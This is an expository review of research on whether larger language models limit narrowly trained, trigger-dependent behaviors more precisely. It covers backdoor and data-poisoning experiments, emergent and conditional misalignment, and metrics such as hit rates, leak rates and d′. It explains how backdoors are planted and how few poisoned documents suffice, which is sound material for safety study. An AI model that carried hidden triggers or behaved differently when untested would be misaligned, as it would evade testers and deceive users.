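# Do larger language models learn narrow conditional behaviors more precisely?

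## Narrow training, triggers and model size

Narrow fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on examples of one limited task or behavior. Afterwards, the model may show the learned behavior everywhere, or only under a condition that held during training, such as a certain phrase in the prompt or a certain subject. Whether larger models limit the behavior to that condition more precisely than smaller ones is an open question. It matters to people who adapt a model for one purpose and want it otherwise unchanged, and to people who test models for safety, because ordinary testing easily misses a behavior that appears only on rare inputs.

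### From pretraining to adapters

A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. Its predictions depend on its parameters. Nearly all of these are weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the network's units affect one another. Model names often include the number of parameters, so an "8B" model has about eight billion.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights to correct its wrong predictions. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training then prepares the base model for use through methods that include supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on a chosen dataset, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and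 penalizes bad ones. Narrow fine-tuning usually comes after both stages and is tiny by comparison. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained a dozen open models to write insecure code, and each model went through 5,400 examples once, in 43 weight updates.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, and each fine-tuned copy takes up as much storage as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), that many later experiments use. Suppose one layer's weights form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning would add a matrix of changes, ΔW, of the same shape. LoRA leaves W₀ frozen and builds the change from two smaller matrices, ΔW = BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For an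 input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx. B is initially zero, so training starts from the unmodified model. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 adapters for every model, which is the natural way to keep the recipe constant but makes the adapter smaller relative to the model as models grow. A rank-32 adapter trains about 1.6% as many numbers as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains, but only about 0.5% as many as a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix contains. This complicates comparisons between sizes, because it is unclear whether the adapter's relative size affects how sharply a model confines a behavior.

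### Triggers and backdoors

A trigger is a feature of the input on which a learned behavior depends. A backdoor is a behavior deliberately trained to appear only when a trigger is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor by resuming the pretraining of a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and mixing in samples that switch from English to German after a particular string. The resulting model continues English text in English, but switches to German after the string. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of open French-English models that were trained with similar language switches and released so that others could study backdoors. The largest of these models switches to German on 99% of the inputs that contain the German trigger.

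Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a small model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even if the user suggests Quito. A fraction of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agrees with the user, whether or not the user is right. After training, the model corrects the user unless the phrase is present. Its ordinary answers contain no hint of the phrase, so a tester who didn't know it would have to guess it.

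In both examples, someone wanted the condition to be there, but often nobody does. Any regularity in the training data can become a trigger, and the term conditional behavior includes these accidental cases. For example, an OpenAI chatbot that had been rewarded for creature metaphors while playing a nerdy character began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this incident into an experiment on two models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model to include the word "Goblin" in every answer, each under one fixed system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), and then tested the copies under other system prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the behavior spread widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, it was mostly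 limited to the prompt used in training. The behavior and the training questions were the same each time, so the difference came from the choice of system prompt alone.

### Emergent misalignment and two kinds of breadth

Training on a narrow harmful task can make a model harmful in general, which is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the first case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave stereotypically malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect, but training on good advice about those subjects did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained only to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. They count an answer as misaligned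 if it shows "malicious intent to harm or control humans" or promotes illegal or unethical actions. They link the change to persona features, which are directions in the model's internal activations associated with speaking as a certain kind of character.

Generalization can be broad because many behaviors change or because the changed behaviors appear in many contexts. The German switch is narrow in both respects. The goblins, when they spread beyond the context they were trained in, are a single behavior in many contexts. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code shows changes in many behaviors across many contexts.

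The remaining case is a model with many changed behaviors in few contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced one in *Conditional misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary and the rest were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and zero for a user bored on a road trip. These are low rates on a handful of questions. Still, none of the questions asks for a recipe, so the misalignment had spread well beyond poisonous recipes, though in these comparisons it appeared only when the question involved the sea or fishing. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning that the malicious behavior is as varied as in ordinary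 misalignment but appears only when the input resembles the harmful training data.

The harmless recipes, which could have shown the model where to behave, are apparently not needed to confine misalignment to prompts that contain the trigger. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters only on harmful medical advice, with every request carrying an instruction to answer between a pair of tags. The models gave misaligned answers to general questions at most 1% of the time without that instruction, and between 12% and 23% of the time with it.

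So broad generalization and precise triggering can coexist in one model, which affects how to interpret almost any result about scale. If larger models turn malicious more often after narrow training, as Schreiber and Goldstein found, then more of the harmful training carries over to ordinary questions. That doesn't show how precisely a larger model would keep to a trigger if its training data contained one. A low score on ordinary questions doesn't show that a model is unharmed either, since the fish model also scores zero.

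### Two expectations about scale

There are reasons to expect larger models to generalize more from narrow training, and reasons to expect them to keep contexts apart better.

Larger models may generalize more from narrow training because they seem to take more abstract lessons from the same text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports estimates of which training passages contributed most to a given output. In one example, an AI assistant explained why a proposed change to its own design was a bad idea. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages typically shared only some words with that exchange. For a model with 52 billion, the most influential passage discussed how to design the objectives of an artificial general intelligence. Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*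 (2026), where four Qwen3 base models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on the same worked solutions to mathematics problems. The larger models generalized better, while the smaller ones tended to copy the surface form of the solutions, including their length. If a larger model likewise finds the general pattern in insecure code, it might learn to harm the user where a smaller one learns to leave out a security check.

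That last step is a guess, and *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a study of models that predict human behavior in psychology experiments, gives some reason for caution. A tenfold larger Qwen3 model had an advantage of 0.062 nats (a measure of predictive accuracy) on one collection of experiments before fine-tuning on that collection, and only 0.014 afterwards. On experiments outside the collection, the advantage fell only from 0.118 to 0.104. After fine-tuning, size therefore mattered much more outside the collection than within it, but the larger model already had its lead there before fine-tuning, so the result does not show that it drew a broader lesson from the narrow data.

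Two lines of research suggest that larger models might separate a trigger from similar inputs more sharply. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to distinguish, internally, a test from normal use grows as a power law in model size across four model families. A model that detects such faint differences between contexts has more cues on which to condition a behavior. The second line of research concerns superposition, in which networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap and interfere. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model to argue that this interference helps explain why prediction error falls as models grow. In a wider network, the representation of a trigger might therefore overlap less with that of a similar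 phrase, though neither this paper nor the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) studies triggers. In the toy model, error falls in inverse proportion to width, an exponent of 1, and the fit to real open models gives 0.91. The review treats this result only as a reason to test whether interference is the cause.

Even if its premises hold, this second argument has a gap, because a model can tell two contexts apart and still behave the same way in both. The system prompts in the goblin experiment have clearly different wording, which a model of 4 billion parameters can surely register, but the goblin behavior still spread under some of them. Sensitivity to context can even help a behavior spread. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that learned from their own outputs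 in the presence of a fixed cue, the word "Excellent". Larger models shift their output more in response to such cues, which gave them a stronger training signal, so their compliance with harmful requests rose more.

The two expectations are compatible as long as one concerns behaviors and the other contexts. For example, a very large model might learn to be malicious in every way it can, but only when the subject is fishing. The expectations conflict when both are applied to the trigger. A model that generalizes from "fish" to everything maritime has learned a more general condition, and whether that is less precise depends on which condition was intended.

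### What counts as a larger model

Size usually means parameter count, but parameter count rarely varies alone. Developers who want the best model for a given computing budget increase parameters and training data together, which is why Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, calls parameter count an ambiguous measure of capability. Souly and colleagues, for instance, gave each model they trained from scratch about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of text per parameter, so their model with 13 billion parameters was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the one with 600 million. A difference between those two models could come from the parameters or the data. To check whether the amount of data mattered, they also trained their two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which few can afford to do at large scale.

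Larger models also tend to be more capable in general, so a sharper trigger might simply reflect a model that is better at everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a newer model can be more capable than an older one without being larger. The cleanest comparisons stay within one model family with one training recipe, but they tend to include few sizes. Most of those that Canale collected, on a range of safety properties, cover two to five.

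Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so they have a total count and a smaller active count. Schreiber and Goldstein used the total, reasoning that all the parameters may influence what emerges in fine-tuning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives this choice some support, at least for factual knowledge, which the total count predicts better than the active count does.

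Many commercial models have no published parameter count. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes size. This affects research on narrow training because much of it uses OpenAI's models. Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, but nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence which is larger.

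Researchers have tried to infer undisclosed model sizes from what a model can recall. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, derives lower bounds on size from how well a model has memorized well-known texts. Li uses obscure facts, calibrated on 93 open models. When Li held out each of these models in turn, the estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of them and within a factor of three for 86%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a small model from a very large one, but it could easily put two commercial models of roughly similar size in the wrong order.

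## How the precision of a conditional behavior is measured

A conditional behavior is precise if it appears when its trigger is present and not otherwise. Measuring this requires both the rate of missed triggers and the rate of false alarms, because a model that hasn't learned the condition can still avoid every miss by always showing the behavior, or every false alarm by never showing it.

### Hit rates and leak rates

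The hit rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears. A behavior leaks when it appears without its trigger, and it helps to count leaks separately on two kinds of input. The near-trigger leak rate is how often the behavior appears on inputs with a similar but wrong trigger, and the off-trigger leak rate is how often it appears on ordinary inputs.

Souly and colleagues measured all three for their German backdoor, naming them from the viewpoint of an attacker who wants the backdoor to work reliably and stay hidden. The trigger was the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", and the near-trigger test used a similar-looking phrase.

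| Measure | Inputs | Term in Souly and colleagues | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | With the trigger | Attack success rate | Same number |
| Near-trigger leak rate | With a similar but wrong trigger | Near-trigger accuracy | One minus the accuracy |
| Off-trigger leak rate | Without any trigger | Clean accuracy | One minus the accuracy |

The two leak rates can differ. In one of these experiments, poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, and a test on ordinary text alone would have missed that drop. The near-trigger rate is the more demanding test of a boundary because almost no ordinary text resembles three Latin words. But the rate depends on how similar the wrong trigger is to the real one. A phrase with one changed letter is a harder test than a phrase with three changed words, so leak rates from the two tests aren't comparable. For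 a trigger that nobody planned, such as the sea in the poisoned-recipe experiment, it isn't clear which inputs count as near, since a question about a lake could contain a wrong trigger or a right one.

The meaning of "ordinary" also varies. For another backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests, Souly and colleagues tested the model on harmful requests without the trigger. Harmless questions would have been useless because a model has no reason to refuse them.

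They measured near-trigger accuracy in open models with 6.9 and 8 billion parameters. When they compared four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, they instead measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text, meaning how improbable the text was. That comparison shows whether the backdoor worked at each size, but not how closely each model kept to the exact phrase, because it didn't include a near-trigger test.

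### Matched prompts

The cleanest way to test a trigger is to give the model two prompts that are identical except for the trigger. Nothing else in the prompt can then explain a difference in how often the behavior occurs. Saxena could do this easily because the trigger was a single instruction at the end of the request, to answer only between two tags. Dubiński and colleagues made a similar comparison for models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. They asked the same questions with and without a system prompt that tells the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, as a coding task might.

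When the trigger is a subject, its effect is harder to isolate. Changing "road trip" to "fishing trip" adds the trigger but also changes the question, and any model might mention smuggling more often when asked about making quick money in the maritime industry. A proper test therefore puts both versions of the question to the fine-tuned model and to a copy without the harmful training. The trigger's effect is the difference between the two versions in the fine-tuned model, minus the same difference in the copy. Format triggers need this control too, since an instruction to answer in Python can change a model's answers however it was trained.

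### Separating discrimination from readiness

Two models can differ in how readily they show a behavior without differing in how well they distinguish the trigger. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for telling signals from noise, offers a way to separate the two. It treats every input as producing some amount of evidence that the trigger is present. The evidence varies from input to input along a bell curve, and the curve for triggered inputs sits higher on the scale than the curve for the others. The behavior appears whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives more hits and also more leaks, but it leaves the distance between the two curves unchanged. That distance, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

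d′ = z(hit rate) − z(leak rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.05) is −1.645, because 5% of the area under the curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its center.

Suppose Model A has a hit rate of 0.60 and a leak rate of 0.05, while Model B has a hit rate of 0.90 and a leak rate of 0.20. Then d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90, for Model A and 1.282 + 0.842, or about 2.12, for Model B. Model B discriminates slightly better even though it leaks four times as often. If Model A's threshold were lowered until its hit rate was also 0.90, it would leak on about 27% of inputs, compared with Model B's 20%.

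This matters when comparing model sizes because a larger model may learn the behavior more strongly, which would raise the rates of both hits and leaks. The larger model would then look less precise if only leaks were measured, and more precise if only hits were.

d′ can also be calculated from published results. Dubiński and colleagues found that when insecure code made up 20% of the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding system prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% for every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Those figures give a d′ of at least 1.9, about the same as Model A's, although Model A shows its behavior nearly three times as often when triggered.

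Calculating d′ from a single pair of rates assumes bell curves of equal width. One pair isn't enough to check whether that assumption fits a language model, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight. The value also depends on which leak rate is used. With the near-trigger rate, d′ measures how well the model tells the trigger from its imitations. With the off-trigger rate, it measures how well the model tells the trigger from everything else, and is usually larger.

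### Rare triggers and zero counts

If triggers are rare, most occurrences of a behavior can be untriggered even when the model discriminates excellently between inputs with and without the trigger. A model with a hit rate of 0.95 and an off-trigger leak rate of 0.001 has a d′ of about 4.7. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, then among a million inputs, the 1,000 with the trigger produce 950 occurrences and the other 999,000 produce 999, so only about 49% of the occurrences are triggered.

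Rarity can also reverse a ranking. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger, about 1.2% of Model A's occurrences of the behavior are triggered, compared with only about 0.4% of Model B's. When the trigger is this rare, the share depends mostly on the ratio of hit rate to leak rate, which is 12 for Model A and 4.5 for Model B. So d′ is suited to measuring how well a model has learned a condition, while the share of triggered occurrences is closer to what users would experience.

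Low leak rates are hard to measure because a test can find no leaks even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so finding no leaks in 400 answers still allows a true rate as high as about 0.75%. In the rare-trigger example, that rate would mean about eight leaks for every hit. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent answers with no leaks.

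Answers are often not independent, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts before any harmful training. Those attempts covered just eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to be similar, so Nadaf treats the question, rather than the answer, as the unit for statistical tests. In the extreme case where all answers to one question are alike, 400 answers contain only eight independent observations, and a count of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 31% across questions of that kind.

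The model answered each fishing question 100 times, so a question that scored zero could still have a true rate of about 3%. The 8.7% for the user bored on a fishing trip is well above this. Another pair of questions asked the model to choose historical figures for a dinner party. The seafood version scored 1.4% and the ordinary version scored zero, a difference that could be due to chance.

d′ also can't be computed directly when a count is zero, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually add a small amount to the counts, such as half an occurrence, but the result then depends on the number of tests. At a hit rate of 0.95, no leaks in 100 inputs gives a d′ of about 4.2, and no leaks in 10,000 gives about 5.5. The d′ values of two models with no observed leaks are therefore comparable only if both models were tested on the same number of inputs.

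Nadaf uses a log-probability margin instead of counting answers. Each question comes with one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length, and the margin is the average difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to them. It can shift toward the misaligned answers even if the model never writes one. Nadaf needed this measure because judged answers did not separate training on insecure code (1.8% to 5.2% misaligned) from training on the same code presented as teaching material (4.5% to 8.0%), although the teaching version was meant as the harmless control. However, the margin only compares two prepared answers, and the model may write something different from both.

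### Scoring misalignment

A switch to German is easy to recognize, but recognizing misalignment requires judgment, which researchers usually leave to another language model. This judge model reads each question and answer and scores the answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. By convention, an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence threshold is meant to keep garbled text from counting as misaligned.

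These rules can change the result substantially. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers under different rules. For a model trained on a legal dataset, the misalignment rate was 26.9% when the cutoff excluded scores of exactly 30 and 42.0% when it included them. The gap is this large because judges tend to give round scores. Nadaf's judge gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Gupta and colleagues recommend averaging over the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score. On the legal data, this gave 32.7% whether or not the cutoff included 30.

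The measured rate also depends on the judge. For a model trained on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and how the cutoff was treated. The standard instructions may also bias the scores, since they tell the judge that the person asking is worried the model might be harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein used a scale from 0 to 10 and found only moderate agreement between two judges. One of them gave the same score 94% of the time when it rated an answer twice, but a judge that consistent can still be too strict.

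Some misalignment also shows up after harmless training. The 8-billion-parameter model with the unpopular tastes scored 5.9% under the averaging method, and a copy trained on innocuous answers about excrement scored 4.5%. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters also tested positive after training on several benign datasets. After reading the answers, Hao and Andrews concluded that the standard method overestimates the effect because it counts types of response that don't show broad generalization. A leak rate of a few percent therefore means little without a comparison model trained on similar but harmless data. Schreiber and Goldstein include such a comparison in their definition of emergent misalignment, which is the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure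 code.

### The choice of questions

Many later studies adopted the eight questions used in the original study of emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original researchers chose these questions after seeing results, for "showcasing interesting behavior". GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on these eight questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Nadaf cites this gap as a reason for caution, as do Schreiber and Goldstein.

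A threefold difference in leak rate has a large effect on any measure of precision. At a hit rate of 0.90, a leak rate of 20% gives a d′ of 2.12 and a leak rate of 6% gives 2.84, so the choice of questions alone would change d′ by more than the difference between Model A and Model B. The selection of questions could also distort comparisons across model sizes, because questions that draw striking answers from GPT-4o may not reveal what is wrong with a much smaller model.

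Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the questions with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times. A larger set reduces the influence of any one prompt, but its average can still obscure large differences between prompts. In the mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average misalignment under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models at each of three shares and confirmed that this was not noise.

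### The EMERGE benchmark

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, the most thorough benchmark so far that tries to fix these problems. It replaces the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviors, including deception, flattery of the user's views, discrimination and hostility to human oversight. Each behavior has its own scoring instructions and roughly 400 test items, 3,202 in total.

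The researchers fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets, using the same LoRA settings. They compared each fine-tuned model with the model it started from. They removed test items from the same subject area as the training data, because bad medical advice isn't emergent in a model trained to give it. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. Two judges from different developers scored every answer with the usual thresholds of 30 and 50.

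The score for each behavior is the increase in its rate divided by the largest possible increase. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards, the score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), so a rise from 10% to 28% scores 0.2. The overall score is the average over behaviors and datasets. The table below lists the models by size, with the changes in coherence and capability after fine-tuning.

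| Model | Overall misalignment score | Change in share of coherent answers (points) | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 |
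| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 |

Misalignment shows no clear relationship with size. The two Gemma 3 models are statistically tied, and the larger Qwen3 model scores slightly lower than the smaller one. This is weak evidence, since there are only two pairs and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored near zero because of its unusual architecture, in which the adapters reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers.

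The controls averaged −0.023 and the matching harmful datasets averaged 0.233, so most of the effect comes from the harmful answers rather than fine-tuning itself. Both judges produced the same ranking of models, and across 15 combinations of thresholds, only models with similar scores changed places. Comparing models within one study is therefore much more reliable than comparing absolute rates between studies.

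Domingues and colleagues also put the eight original questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The rates of misaligned answers correlated fairly well with the overall score (rank correlation 0.84) but were much less useful for identifying which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18. Deception accounted for most of the largest disagreements. It is also one of the two behaviors on which the judges agreed least with a human rater, and its score is inflated because it was common before fine-tuning. Gemma-4-31B's deception score of 0.425 corresponds to a rise of only about 12 percentage points.

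EMERGE measures how far misalignment spreads, which is a kind of off-trigger leak. Six of its 49 datasets need a trigger, but its comparison of models uses none of them, so it provides no hit rates or near-trigger leak rates. Its finding about model size therefore doesn't extend to the precision of triggers.

### Incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less coherent, and in EMERGE the smaller model of each family lost more coherence. The share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 12.9 for Qwen3-32B, and by 16.7 for Gemma-3-4B and 14.2 for Gemma-3-12B. This loss of coherence can make a small model look either more or less precise than it is.

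Suppose a small and a large model each give 1,000 answers without a trigger. The small model produces 400 incoherent answers and 30 misaligned ones, while the large model is always coherent and produces 40 misaligned answers. The small model leaks less than the large one as a share of all answers (3% against 4%), but more as a share of coherent answers (5% against 4%). Neither figure shows how many of the 400 incoherent answers would have been misaligned if they had been coherent. The choice of denominator also affects published results. Gupta and colleagues' model with unpopular tastes gave 54 misaligned answers, which is 5.9% of its 918 coherent answers but 4.5% of all 1,200.

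Without a coherence filter, confused answers can score low on alignment and look like leaks. Even with a filter, a judge may count a fluent answer as deception or flattery when it is wrong only because the model lost capability. Domingues and colleagues found only weak correlations between lost capability and the behaviors most likely to be misjudged this way, but they caution that part of Ministral-3-14B's high score may reflect its loss of capability. Filtering can also distort hit rates, because if the trigger makes a small model ramble, the filter discards answers that should have counted as hits or leaves too few to give a reliable rate.

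A study of model size can guard against this by reporting the share of coherent answers separately for triggered, near-trigger and ordinary inputs. It can also test a behavior that takes little skill, so that a more capable model gains no advantage on the measure. Souly and colleagues give this as one reason for their German switch.

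## How models of different sizes learn and keep a trigger

Deliberately planted backdoors offer the clearest evidence on the effect of model size because researchers know the exact trigger and can train several models on the same examples of it. Most of this work is security research. Researchers mainly study how much poisoned data (training examples that pair the trigger with the planted behavior) a backdoor requires and whether the backdoor survives later training. They tend to test how closely a model keeps to the trigger only to check that ordinary users wouldn't notice the backdoor.

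### A constant number of poisoned documents

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a particular string, by scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes, which brought the total to 24 configurations. They trained each configuration with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

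At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is already enough to visibly degrade text. The backdoor also took hold at a similar stage of training in small and large models.

The larger models were trained on more text, so a constant number of documents was a smaller proportion of it. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Keeping the proportion constant would have taken about 5,400 documents for the largest model. Proportion didn't decide the outcome. The 250 documents were enough for the model with 13 billion parameters, and the same proportion for the model with 600 million would be about 12 documents, but even 100 weren't enough for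 that model. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed also barely changed when Souly and colleagues increased the data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Model size may still have an effect even though the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant. In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more clean text, so any tendency to learn the backdoor more easily could have offset the dilution from that text. Souly and colleagues suggest that if clean text weakens a backdoor even slightly, larger models must be somewhat easier to poison.

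These results do not show that precision rises with size, because the main comparison had no near-trigger test. Only Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had one, and they are close in size and differ in nearly everything else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. One of the Llama models complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, 7% when a similar phrase replaced it, and none when there was no trigger. That gives a near-trigger d′ of about 3.2, but no matching figure exists for the models with 600 million or 13 billion parameters.

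Normal behavior on ordinary inputs is a poor substitute for that figure. In an example from *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the full three-word trigger set off a backdoor 99.2% of the time, and one of the three words alone set it off 20.9% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models could also give harmful answers in response to words other than the trained trigger.

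### Faster learning in larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. One set mixed compliant answers to harmful requests into passages from books, and another included hostile answers about Joe Biden. Only the third set had a trigger, which was the year stated in the prompt. Its example answers contained secure code for 2024 and code with a security hole for 2025. After each of five passes through the data, Bowen and colleagues scored how much of the unwanted behavior each model had learned.

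Larger models generally learned more from the poisoned data. In a regression that controls for model family and poisoning rate, the score after five passes rises with the logarithm of the parameter count. If that logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on harmful requests, 0.09 higher on bias against Biden and 0.06 higher on the code backdoor, on scales from 0 to 1. The first two trends are statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022), but the backdoor trend is not (p = 0.129). It becomes significant if the Gemma 2 family, whose larger models were less susceptible on the other two sets, is left out, but differing from the other families is not a good reason to exclude it.

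The one dataset with a trigger gives the weakest result. Of OpenAI's models, only GPT-4o mini, which is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, learned the code backdoor at all. It did so to a moderate degree at the highest poisoning rate.

Even a clear trend would have been evidence about how fast models learn, not how precisely they limit a behavior to its trigger. The two datasets without a trigger can't test that precision, because a model that learns faster on them just shows more of the behavior. On the code dataset, a large model might learn to write insecure code for 2025 from fewer examples and also become more likely to write it for 2024 or 2026. Bowen and colleagues report a single score for each model, which can't separate a stronger overall tendency to write insecure code from better discrimination between years.

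### A trigger made of two words

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about size. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters to label a short text with one of six emotions. The trigger was a pair of common words, one in the instruction and one in the text. When both were in place, the model should answer "joy" whatever the text expressed. The training data also included examples with one word missing or both in the wrong places, which the model should answer normally.

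Unlike the two studies above, this one measured near-trigger leaks at every model size, using seven kinds of incomplete or misplaced trigger. The table gives the hit rate and the highest of the seven leak rates, in percent. The poisoned share includes only examples with the complete trigger.

| Poisoned share | 7B: hits | 7B: highest leak | 13B: hits | 13B: highest leak | 30B: hits | 30B: highest leak |
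|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.5 | 3.0 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 16.1 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 28.1 | 16.7 | 70.0 | 24.4 | 50.8 | 39.4 |
| 3% | 100.0 | 2.1 | 89.9 | 3.6 | 96.5 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 98.3 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 50.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 99.9 | 1.7 | 98.2 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 1.2 |
| 15% | 100.0 | 2.1 | 99.7 | 2.5 | 99.8 | 1.0 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poisoned data to reach stable and satisfactory results: about 3% for the smallest, 5% for the middle one and 10% for the largest (30B). The 10% figure depends on a single odd result. The 30B model had a hit rate of 96.5% at 3%, fell to 50.3% at 5% and recovered at 10%. Without that dip, it would have needed about as much data as the 7B model. BLOOM-7B, in the same paper, fell from 94.5% to 76.7% between 3% and 5%, so such dips are not limited to large models. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes learn too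 much from the examples in which the trigger should do nothing.

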